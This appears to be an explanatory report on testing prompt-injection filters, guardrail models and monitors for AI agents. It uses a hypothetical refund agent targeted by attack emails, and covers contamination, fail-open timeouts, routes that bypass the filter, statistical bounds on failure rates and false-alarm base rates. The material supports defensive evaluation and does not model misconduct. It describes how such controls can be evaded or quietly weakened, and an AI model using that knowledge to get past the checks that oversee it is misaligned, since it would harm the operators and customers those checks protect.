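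Part of the gap could come from the mix of prompts, since about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right and so scores better on the public set. Young's totals can be used to check the harmful prompts separately. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its fall was real. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8% overall, but almost all of that apparent fall came from the mix, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set.

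Young suggests that some models may have seen the public prompts in training, which researchers call contamination, but says that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts were also harder. Most of the public ones asked for something openly harmful, while the new ones hid a harmful purpose behind a plausible professional reason, and Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed. This difference can be seen by reading the prompts, but the evidence for contamination is the size of the gap in results. The new prompts were not much harder for LlamaGuard, which fits either explanation. Qwen3Guard may have learned the public prompts, or it may be good at spotting open requests and bad at spotting disguised ones.

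Either way, the 91.0% was a poor guide to how Qwen3Guard would handle unfamiliar attacks. If the filter has learned the test emails, the operator needs new ones, which need not be harder. If the old emails were too easy, the operator needs harder ones.

To find out which applies, the refund company can have someone outside the filter team write a counterpart to each of the 30 templates, making the same demand in different words, with about the same degree of disguise. If the filter blocks the originals but misses many counterparts, it has probably learned the originals. A separate set of better-disguised emails tests how well the filter handles harder cases.

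Young's exact percentages shouldn't be applied to the refund filter. The models tested are now at least a year old, and the prompts were single English messages that attackers could not adapt to the filter's responses.

### Blind test data and NIST's guidance

Hiding the test from the people who build a filter is the safest way to keep the filter from being fitted to it. The International Network recommends separate datasets for adjusting a test setup and for producing the final score, and tells evaluators not to look at the final set until they finish adjusting. The same rule suits a team choosing a filter's blocking threshold.

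The refund company should split its data by template. If 15 variants of a template go to the filter team and the other 5 go into the final test, the team has in effect seen all 20.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a blind testing programme, started in July 2026, in which organisations submit models for testing on data that NIST keeps private. Others can contribute data and tasks. The programme launched with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. According to NIST's *FAQs* on the programme, the first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. None of them tests a security control, and NIST warns that results may not carry over to new data and tasks and are not an endorsement. An AITE score therefore does not show that a vendor's filter stops attacks.

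Google DeepMind is piloting another approach, which uses cryptographically secure environments so that people can trust results from benchmarks whose contents are private (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

The refund company can do something much simpler by having an outsider write a set of attack emails, run them once and give the filter team only the counts. If an outside vendor hosts the filter, the vendor may have kept copies of the emails, so the assessor should ask before anyone reuses the set. Emails that the team or the vendor has seen can go into the nightly suite. The outsider then writes new ones, though keeping them secret doesn't make them realistic.

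An operator may say that its tests follow NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST published this as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so an assessor should cite it as a draft. Its practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. They mainly concern measuring what models can do, although NIST says many also apply to properties such as robustness. Following them would probably make the operator's tests easier to check and repeat, but would not establish that the filter works.

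Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to put more weight on repeated runs. They tested 14 models, running each task five times, and found that the same agent often got different results under identical conditions. They also recommended rewording the inputs and deliberately causing faults such as time-outs. The agents often handled real technical faults well but could fail when the same request was reworded.

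### Matching the test to the live system

Results from testing a copy of a system apply to the live system only where the two match. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version and all settings, and to keep full logs as well as summary scores. The assessor can then compare those records with the live system.

| What to compare | What to check | What could go wrong |
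|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Filter, agent, instructions, threshold and order of controls, on the test date and now | The company raised the threshold after customers complained |
| Languages | Languages in a month of live email and in the test | Every test email is in English, but a fifth of customers write in Spanish |
| Files | Every file type the agent can open | The test has no scanned letters or spreadsheets |
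| Tool calls | Whether the test agent could call a realistic payment service | The test agent could only write text, so it could not have paid anyone |
| Routes | Every way in which text or a command can reach the agent | A nightly job sends old emails straight to the agent |
| Filter failure | What happens to an email when the filter gives no verdict | The agent processes the email unscreened |

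Small differences in how a control is set up can greatly change its results. Young ran five of the guardrail models with seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point, but that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. In the same experiment, between 13% and 21% of an NVIDIA model's outputs could not be read as verdicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that putting the same safeguards in a different order creates a different system, because an early safeguard may change what a later one receives. The International Network points out that the same model can also behave differently when another provider runs it, because providers may compress the model or limit how much text it can read.

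To check the routes, the assessor should start from the payment service and the agent's model and list every program permitted to call them, because starting from the filter would reveal only the traffic that goes through it. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), from a podcast for software testers, recommends trying to reach the model without going through the guardrail. It also suggests testing a blocked message, a blocked reply and a forbidden tool call in a single conversation, since a filter that reads only text may not check actions.

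The easiest difference to overlook is what happens when the filter itself fails. A system "fails closed" if it then stops the traffic, and "fails open" if it lets the traffic through unscreened. The refund company may have chosen to fail open so that customers don't have to wait. If the filter times out on 1% of emails, and attacks time out as often as other mail, about 10 of the month's 1,000 attacks will reach the agent unscreened, even if the filter makes no mistakes on the rest. The nightly script may be counting its own time-outs as blocks, in which case it records a pass for an event that would let an attack through in live use.

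To check this, a tester uses a copy of the live system and makes the filter time out, then return a server error, then give an unreadable verdict. During each failure, the tester sends a harmless email and a test attack and records whether each one reached the agent. AI in Testing Daily advises that the application stop safely and log the failure. For a refund agent, holding the email for a person to read would be a reasonable way to stop safely.

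### Planting failures to test the test

A test suite that has always shown 100% may be unable to detect failures. The assessor can test this by causing failures on purpose and checking whether the score falls. Alotaibi and Ahmed's study includes such a check. Without any safeguard, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time, which shows that their test could register failures. This makes the 3% success rate with the guard model much stronger evidence that the guard model blocks the attack.

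For the refund agent, an authorised tester works on a copy of the system and writes down the expected result before each change:

1. Switch the filter off. The nightly suite should now report close to 0% blocked. If it still reports 100%, it is measuring something other than the filter, such as emails that never arrive.
2. Replace the filter with one that blocks everything. The attack tests should all pass and the tests with harmless emails should all fail. If nothing fails, the suite has no harmless emails or ignores their results.
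3. Loosen the threshold until the filter misses a known group of emails. The suite should report those emails as failures, and the alert should reach the person responsible.
4. Make the filter time out. The suite should record errors and no passes.
5. Give the AI scorer 20 transcripts in which the agent plainly paid a forbidden refund, mixed in with ordinary ones. It should flag all 20.

Whoever reviews the results should not know when the tester plants a failure, because people look harder when they expect one. Afterwards, the tester restores the original settings, reruns the suite, and removes the planted results from the company's figures.

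Planted failures are usually more obvious than real ones, so a scorer that flags all 20 planted transcripts may still miss a real forbidden refund when the customer's story is plausible and the agent's reply is polite. Flagging only 12 of the 20 would show that the scorer has a serious problem, but the figure for sensitivity should come from the labelled sample.

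## Calculating what a pass rate proves

Suppose the script correctly scored all 600 emails as blocked, and the emails are a fair sample of what attackers send. The filter could still let some attacks through, because 600 emails may be too few to include one that it misses. An assessor can calculate how high the filter's failure rate could be.

### Zero failures in 600 tests

Let *p* be the probability that the filter misses an attack, and let *n* be the number of tests. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no other result more or less likely, the filter blocks all *n* attacks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor then finds the value of *p* at which a clean run would be an unlikely piece of luck. By convention, this is the value at which it would happen 5% of the time:

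> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 600 tests, *p* is 0.0050, or 0.50%. This is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 such runs would have no failures. At 0.50%, about 5 of the month's 1,000 attacks would get past the filter.

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same answer, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, and describes the approximation as good enough when there are more than 30 patients.

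The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't work when a control passes every test. It multiplies the failure rate by the pass rate, so with no failures it gives a margin of zero, however few tests were run. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (Jovanovic and Zalenski, 1997) warns that the common approximations cannot be applied when there are no failures. An assessor who sees "100% ± 0%" on a dashboard should suspect this mistake.

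The 95% confidence level is a choice. At 99%, the bound for the refund agent's filter is 0.76%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the formula at 90% confidence to plan a small trial. Up to 31% of patients on a certain cancer drug suffer permanent hearing loss, and the trial would test whether a second drug might protect them. If 7 patients take both drugs and none loses hearing, the rate with both drugs is probably below 31%. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but not to call the treatment safe.

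The formula applies only when a run has no failures. If the filter had missed 1 of the 600 emails, the exact 95% bound would be 0.79%. The assessor should leave out of the count any tests that gave no verdict, such as emails that timed out. If an AI scorer catches only 60% of real failures, the assessor should divide the bound by 0.60. For 600 transcripts in which the scorer found no failures, that raises the bound from 0.50% to 0.83%.

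A bound on the rate does not cap the number of failures in a particular month. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise treating the 3 in the rule as a reasonable upper limit on events in a future sample. If the filter's true failure rate were 0.5%, it would miss an average of 5 attacks a month, but 9 or more in about one month in 15.

The overall bound also does not apply to each part of the test. If only 20 of the 600 emails were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish emails is 14%. The bound is also higher for someone who wants to rule out several kinds of failure at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version, which divides 0.05 by the number of kinds before taking the logarithm. If the company checks 600 runs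 of the whole agent for ten kinds of failure, such as a leaked address or a false promise, and finds none, it can be 95% confident that all ten rates are below 0.88%.

### Many attempts at a small chance

Because attackers can try more than once, a filter with a low failure rate can still be likely to let an attack through. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of getting past the filter, the probability that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. For 1,000 attempts, it is above 99%.

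The attempts don't need to have equal chances. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for the probability of at least one success:

> 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The probability that at least one of many attacks succeeds can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work. If each prompt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 prompts works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each reply may do much better than that, because the attempts are then no longer independent.

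The clean nightly suite doesn't prove the refund company's claim that at most 1 campaign in 200 (0.5%) would end with a forbidden refund. The suite's 0.5% bound applies to single emails, and a campaign can contain 20. If each email independently has a 0.5% chance of getting past the filter, at least one of 20 will get past it 9.5% of the time.

The agent might still refuse to pay. But to prove its claim from the filter tests alone, the company would need to show that the filter misses at most 0.025% of emails, which would take about 12,000 independent tests without a miss. Alternatively, it could simulate whole campaigns against a copy of the agent. About 600 campaigns without a payment would be enough, if they were independent and the simulated attackers behaved like real ones.

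### Twenty variants of one template

The nightly suite's 600 emails come from 30 templates, with 20 variants of each. If the filter blocks one variant of a template, it will probably block most of the other 19, so each extra variant adds less evidence than a new template would. Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey several patients from each doctor's practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that if all the patients in a practice were identical, measuring more than one would have no advantage.

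Statisticians describe the similarity by a correlation that usually lies between 0 and 1. At 0, variants of one template are no more alike in their results than emails from different templates. At 1, the filter either blocks all 20 variants or misses all 20. The usual correction divides the number of tests by the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (variants per template − 1) × correlation

If the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, and the 600 tests count as about 57 independent tests. Putting 57 into the formula for a clean run gives a bound of 5.1%, or about 51 of the month's 1,000 attacks.

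The 5.1% figure is rough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting a reduced number of tests into the exact formula. The design effect describes how correlation makes an average less precise, but the assessor needs the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which assumes that each template has its own failure rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution. Some templates would then have moderate failure rates and would probably show at least one miss among 20 variants. A clean run is therefore stronger evidence than the rough method implies.

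| Assumed correlation | Tests that the 600 count as | Rough 95% bound | Beta-binomial 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 207 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 57 | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, both methods give a bound more than five times the 0.50% the company would get by ignoring the templates. Kaur recommends reporting a bound that assumes independent tests alongside one that allows for correlation.

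An assessor cannot estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because the estimate depends on whether failures cluster in a few templates. The assessor has to assume a value or measure it elsewhere, for example in the earlier check where a tester loosened the filter's threshold until it missed some emails. If the filter then missed nearly every variant of three templates and none of the rest, the correlation is close to 1, and if the misses were scattered across all 30 templates, it is close to 0. The correlation may be different at the live threshold, so the assessor should also calculate the bound for a higher value.

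Work on ordinary AI benchmarks suggests that the problem is common. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) grouped similar prompts in widely used benchmarks and found that treating every prompt as independent consistently overstates the amount of evidence. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated that telling apart two models adjacent in a ranking would take 432 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for correlation within 14 categories. When groups are large, even a small correlation can greatly increase the number of questions needed.

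Writing more variants of each template barely helps. With 100 variants of each, the company would have 3,000 emails, but at a correlation of 0.5 they would count as 59 tests, up from 57. If it instead wrote one email for each of 600 unrelated templates, the bound would return to 0.50%.

The company also can't add up its nightly runs to get a tighter bound. If the filter always gives the same email the same verdict, the last 29 of 30 clean nights add nothing to what the company knows about other attacks. Applying the formula to all 18,000 results would give a bound of 0.017%, which those results would not justify.

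Repeating a test is more useful for the agent behind the filter, since its responses can vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each harmful prompt 20 times on a small Meta model. The verdict from a single run differed from the majority verdict of the 20 for about 7.5% of prompts, and using three runs reduced this to about 5%. A few runs can also miss rare failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that most prompts looked free of failures when several models answered each one three times, but failures appeared with more repetition.

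A tester who repeats prompts has to be careful about whether to count prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that 4 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of harmful prompts that produce such a response. But users receive responses, and nobody can calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, because Anthropic didn't report the number. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful.

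### How far a clean result should move the assessor

An assessor usually wants to know whether the failure rate is acceptable, and a bound answers this only indirectly. Kaur's paper, from July 2026, compares two possible rates. Suppose the company would find it unacceptable for the filter to miss 1% of attacks but could accept 0.5%. The likelihood ratio for a clean run is the probability of that run at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

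> likelihood ratio = [(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005)]⁶⁰⁰ = 0.049

The clean run is about 20 times less likely at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. An assessor who had thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the unacceptable one from 50% to about 5%. But if the unacceptable rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%, the clean run would be 0.74 times as likely at the unacceptable rate, and the probability would fall only to 43%. At rates that low, the filter would often pass all 600 tests whether or not it was good enough.

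Kaur calculated how many clean, independent tests it takes to reach various standards of evidence. In each case, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one:

| What the clean result should do | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the unacceptable rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Happen less than 5% of the time at the unacceptable rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
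| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

If the refund company's 600 tests were independent, they would meet three of the standards for a 1% failure rate and none for 0.1%. If the correlation between variants were 0.5, they would meet none of the standards for either rate.

Well-known public tests have the same limits. StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, has a 73.1% chance of missing a failure that happens 1 time in 1,000. With 600 independent tests, the chance of missing it is still 55%. Kaur also calculates that, with a practical limit of 100,000 tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a failure rate below about 1 in 72,000.

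Kaur nevertheless argues against dismissing benchmarks, because they can provide strong evidence about common failures. AdvBench, another public set, has 520 prompts. A model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five of them, and would pass all of them only 0.5% of the time. A result with no failures divides the odds that the model's failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 14. Even a result with one failure would divide those odds by about 7, because a model with a 1% failure rate would usually fail more than once.

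If a control's true failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a test with one failure raises the odds that it is the higher rate by about 54%, while a test with no failures lowers them by only 23%. When even a very low failure rate is unacceptable, a single failure may therefore be the most informative result in the test, and an operator shouldn't dismiss it because the overall pass rate is high.

How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If wrongly accepting the filter would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly delaying it, and the assessor starts from even odds, Kaur's rule requires a result that divides the odds against the filter by 100. An assessor who starts out doubting the filter needs stronger evidence. If the starting odds were 9 to 1 that the refund filter misses 1% of attacks, 600 clean tests would still leave a 30% probability that it does.

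Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also want analysts to state what they believed before the test. They argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions when used in later calculations. If the refund company budgets for 5 missed attacks a month because the bound is 0.50%, it will probably set aside too much. If it had first treated every failure rate as equally likely, its average estimate after 600 clean tests would be 0.17%, or fewer than 2 missed attacks a month. Another standard starting assumption would halve that estimate. The choice of assumption has a large effect when the data contain no failures, so the assessor should state it and base it on relevant evidence, such as how similar filters did on unfamiliar attacks.

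Comparing two versions of a filter takes even more tests. A company would need about 3,679 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one has halved a 1% failure rate. The refund company's suite could not reliably show that filter 3.2 is better than 3.1.

Kaur's calculations use assumed failure rates and decades-old mathematics, but operators seldom publish enough data for anyone to apply that mathematics. In nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

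### What NIST's statistical models add

The 600 emails support two statements, and each needs its own calculation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the test questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

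If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same email, its benchmark accuracy on the 600 emails is 100%, with no uncertainty. The bounds of 0.50% and above apply to generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An operator could therefore be right that one filter beat another on a test but have little reason to expect the same result on new emails.

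Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which uses the results of all the systems on all the questions to estimate how capable each system is and how hard each question is. They tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. When the statistical model's assumptions held, its estimates of generalized accuracy were much the same as those from simple averages, but with narrower margins of error. It requires more assumptions than an average, although evaluators can check some of them against the data.

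The model also separates differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same question. A group of language models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical arguments. On the table task, some questions were much harder than others, but the language models were fairly consistent when they retried a question. The logic questions were more alike in difficulty, but the language models were less consistent on each one.

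For the refund company, a 2% failure rate could mean that the agent always falls for 2% of attacks, or that it falls for every attack 2% of the time. In the first case, an attacker who finds an email that works can use it again and again. In the second, any attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

If one filter blocks every email, a mixed model can't estimate how much the templates differ, because the results contain no variation. The company would have to include results on the same emails from other filters or from looser settings. The benchmarks in NIST's report measured what models know and how they reason, so the report doesn't show how well the method works for security controls. Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, which leaves out new kinds of attack.

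### Estimating failures that are too rare to count

If a failure happens once in 100,000 attempts, estimating its rate by counting failures takes hundreds of thousands of tests. Researchers have developed methods that need far fewer tests because they use more information than whether each test passed.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure the probability that each prompt produces a harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. For the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, they fit a line relating the probability, on a transformed scale, to how rare such prompts are. They extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

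To check the method, the researchers generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with results from the full sets. Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

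Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little computation, but the result may not match the risk of a harmful answer that is worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for key terms. The forecasts still did fairly well, but this required 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The method also needs some prompts with a measurable chance of failure. If the refund company runs each attack 100 times and the agent never pays, the company has no measurable failure rates to fit a line to.

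The method predicts what happens with more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers, and they assumed that prompts in live use would come from the same source as the test prompts.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz published another approach in October 2026. It applies when developers have trained a model to stop doing something and want to know how often it still does it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the example of a model trained to write secure code for comparing two secret passwords. In 2,000 attempts, it typically makes no mistakes. Their method has three steps:

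1. **Amplify.** The researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to each next word before and after the safety training. They then reverse that change and exaggerate it until the failure becomes common.
2. **Locate.** They choose how far to exaggerate by measuring how much the model's output changes, without having to label any answers. The failure should be common enough to count but not so common that the rate has levelled off.
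3. **Estimate.** They label about 1,000 answers at that setting. The number of failures gives the amplified rate, and the word probabilities in the failed answers show how fast the rate changes with amplification. Extending that trend back to the original model gives its failure rate.

In the password example, 124 of 1,024 amplified answers were failures, which is plenty for an estimate. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates the researchers had measured directly, some as low as a few in 100,000. One estimate was about five times too high, and another, for one of the rarest failures in the study, was about eight times too low. Low estimates are more worrying because they make a model look safer than it is.

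ALE needs the model's word probabilities from before and after the safety training. A company that rents a model usually has neither the earlier version nor the full probabilities, so it would have to ask the developer to do the calculation. The researchers tested ALE only on versions of one small open model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts for short pieces of code.

Other methods of estimating how often rare failures occur also have their own typical errors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several on very small language models, for events as rare as one in a billion. Some methods often estimated exactly zero because they never found an input that caused the event, while another tended to overestimate. The researchers conclude that the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. An assessor of the refund agent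 would normally prefer an overestimate, since an underestimate could lead the company to approve an agent that pays attackers.

Jones et al. and Reichherzer et al. estimated how often a language model gives a certain kind of answer, which only partly determines whether an attack succeeds. Neither group tested a complete guarded system, with filters, permission limits and an agent that can act. If a vendor uses either method to claim that such a system fails once in 100,000 attacks, the assessor should ask for direct tests showing that the forecasts hold for the whole system at failure rates high enough for testers to count failures.

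## Moving from single controls to live traffic

A filter that does well in tests can still raise mostly false alarms in live use, because attacks make up a much smaller share of live traffic than of most test sets. A second filter may also add less protection than the two filters' separate test results suggest.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the refund agent's filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. It flags 950 of the month's 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless emails, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 alarms are real.

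If the company had tested the same filter on 600 attacks and 600 harmless emails, 570 of its 576 alarms (99%) would have been real. The filter makes mistakes at the same rates in both cases, and only the mix of emails differs. The share of alarms that are real, which researchers call precision, is:

> precision = (attack share × detection rate) / (attack share × detection rate + harmless share × false alarm rate)

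*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this calculation to computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the thing being tested for is. Its example is a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting about ten records. If a detector flagged all of the break-in records but also 1 in every 1,000 harmless ones, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

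With a 100% detection rate and a false alarm on 1 event in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits how useful such a detector can be, but acknowledged that he had assumed the numbers of records and break-ins.

The refund filter behaves in the same way. If it caught every attack, the share of real alarms would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Since the company doesn't know how many attacks it receives, it should follow the advice of *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) and report precision for a plausible range. With a detection rate of 95%, the shares of real alarms are:

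| Attacks per 1,000,000 emails | False alarm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 91% | 99% |

For any published precision figure, an assessor should check what share of the cases were attacks. *StepShield* (2026), a study of detectors for rogue AI agents, reports that about 60% of its best detector's alarms would be real "even at realistic base rates". But the calculation uses the share of rogue cases in the test set, which is 8.1%. If 1 case in 1,000 were rogue, the same error rates would make only 1.7% of the alarms real.

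Such tests usually contain a high share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They then calculated how one of their own detectors would perform if attackers had hijacked 2% of an agent's sessions. Out of 1,000 sessions, it would raise 203 alarms, and about 15 of them would be real. The detector had scored 0.879 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but that scale does not account for how rare attacks are.

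A filter can look better than it is when it is judged by the share of unflagged emails that are harmless. The refund filter misses 50 attacks among 989,060 unflagged emails, so the company could truthfully say that 99.995% of the emails the filter lets through are harmless. With no filter at all, 99.9% of emails would be harmless.

### Harmless emails that look like attacks

A detector's false alarm rate depends on which harmless sessions the testers use. Abbasi and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 12% of its alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 4% if they were all hard to tell from attacks.

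In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection filter that scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, which combines detection rate and precision. About half of their test prompts were attacks. At the refund agent's ratio of 999 harmless prompts for each attack, only 7% of the filter's alarms would be real. The filter also blocked 31% of harmless prompts on subjects such as security or how to instruct a model. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so the 31% doesn't estimate the false alarm rate in live use.

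Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. At any setting that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the filter still blocked at least 23% of the difficult prompts on average, because it gave many of them very high attack scores. Training it on extra harmless examples that the researchers had written cut false alarms on similar prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but barely changed the rate on prompts from public collections.

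One difficult case for the refund company is a customer who forwards a suspicious email that claims to come from the company and asks whether it is genuine. Testers should include such emails in roughly the same proportion as in live traffic and report their false alarm rate separately.

### How staff respond to false alarms

If the filter only flags emails, someone has to check 10,940 alarms a month. At three minutes each, that takes 547 hours, or more than three people working full time. If the filter blocks the emails it flags, it blocks 9,990 harmless ones a month, ten times as many as the company's claim allows. Either way, the company's staff have a reason to stop the alarms.

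Security staff may ignore a control's alarms. Axelsson thought that a low share of real alarms would quickly "teach" a security officer to do so, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are attackers, but a system is useless if nobody acts on its alarms.

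Or they may loosen the threshold. If this cuts the refund filter's false alarm rate to 0.1% and its detection rate to 70%, alarms fall to 1,699, of which 41% are real, so the queue looks much better. But the number of attacks that reach the agent rises from 50 a month to 300. The filter may still score 100% on the nightly suite if the suite's 600 emails are obvious enough for it to catch.

A threshold that works on one set of harmless messages may not work on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail on the replies of two models, with a threshold that gave no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each. On new kinds of harmless tasks, the guardrail flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of the other's. For the first model, the stricter standard for raising an alarm also cut detections from 11 out of 19 to 1 out of 19. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*,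 one safeguard's threshold was meant to block 1% of harmless prompts, but it blocked 26% of those in a different collection.

Limiting false alarms can also silence a detector. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested detectors that warn when an agent is about to fail at its task, rather than when it is under attack. With thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate, the detector raised no alarms in 25 of 48 test runs. An operator might mistake that silence for a sign that the agent was working well.

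*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) points out that a live system must fix its threshold in advance. But the researchers chose theirs using the same harmless data they used to measure false alarms, and they acknowledge that this favours the detectors. They also measured the share of tasks in which the detector wrongly flagged at least one item, which matters for agents that read many documents. If the refund agent reads ten documents per case and the filter wrongly flags 1% of documents, nearly 10% of harmless cases will include a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

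An assessor can look for loosened thresholds and ignored alarms in the company's records. *Persona Guardrail* logs the decision, policy version and final outcome for every message, and tracks how often the guardrail blocks. If alarms fall sharply after a settings change while traffic stays the same, someone has probably loosened the filter. A growing list of exempt senders or file types can also loosen it without any change to the threshold. If staff close alarms within seconds, or hundreds at once, they are probably not reading them.

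*Persona Guardrail* warns that block rates are not error rates, and that measuring errors requires cases whose correct labels are known. Reviewers can estimate the number of false alarms with little work by reading a random sample of the alarms. If they read 400 of the 10,940 alarms and find that 35 are real, there are about 9,980 false alarms, or about 1% of the month's harmless emails. They can't estimate the detection rate from the alarms, because the alarms don't include the attacks that the filter missed.

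*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) considers how to set guardrails for a human reviewer who gets tired. At each threshold, it reports the share of dangerous actions allowed, the share of safe actions sent to the reviewer and the share of actions decided automatically. Its reviewers were language models simulating people, so it offers little evidence about how real staff behave. Still, an operator who can produce those three figures has at least considered the threshold's trade-offs.

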